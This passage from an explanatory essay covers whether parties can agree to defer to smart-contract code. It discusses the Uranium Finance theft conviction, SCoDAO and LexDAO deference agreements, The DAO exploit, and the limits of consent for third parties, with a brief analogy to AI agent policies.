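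In autumn 2026, a jury in a third New York case took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering for taking more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

### Can people agree to accept the code's mistakes?

People who favour deferring to code can reply that adults are entitled to take risks knowingly. Two trading firms might prefer an occasional unjust result to years of litigation about what their program was meant to do. Companies that exchange orders electronically have long signed master agreements about the effect of those messages. Hinkes (2021) discusses these agreements alongside later attempts to bind members of blockchain organisations to code.

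Some of those later attempts are more careful than The DAO's terms. The authors of *SCoDAO Simple Code Deference Agreement for DAO* do not treat the code as the text of the contract. The parties instead sign an ordinary contract in which they promise not to dispute the program's results in court, except in certain narrow circumstances. This avoids the awkward claim that a program expresses everything the parties meant. LexDAO (2022), in a proposal to Wyoming legislators, suggested that an organisation should choose one of three levels when it registers:

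- Presumptive deference: the code runs the organisation, and people intervene only in emergencies.
- Qualified deference: people mostly leave the code alone but update it from time to time.
- Imperfect deference: a traditional written agreement controls, and code helps with tasks such as voting.

This approach seems sensible for professionals who can inspect the program, limit how much they invest and afford to lose it. It is less convincing for The DAO's 11,000 members. The fund's own developers had missed the flaw, so members could not have knowingly accepted that particular risk. They could have accepted the general risk of undiscovered bugs, but the broad support for refunds suggests that many had not expected to bear it.

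The exceptions also bring back some of the uncertainty that deference was meant to remove. If an agreement lets members challenge a result caused by an "exploit", someone has to decide whether the attacker exploited The DAO or used one of its features, which was the original dispute.

Consent is also limited because the parties can give up only their own claims. Two traders cannot agree that securities law doesn't apply to what they sell to the public, or that a third person has no remedy when their program harms her. A similar limit applies when a developer writes a policy that its AI agent must satisfy. Customers may agree to treat the policy as their whole contract, but a pedestrian hit by the agent's car has not, and a court will judge the collision by traffic law.
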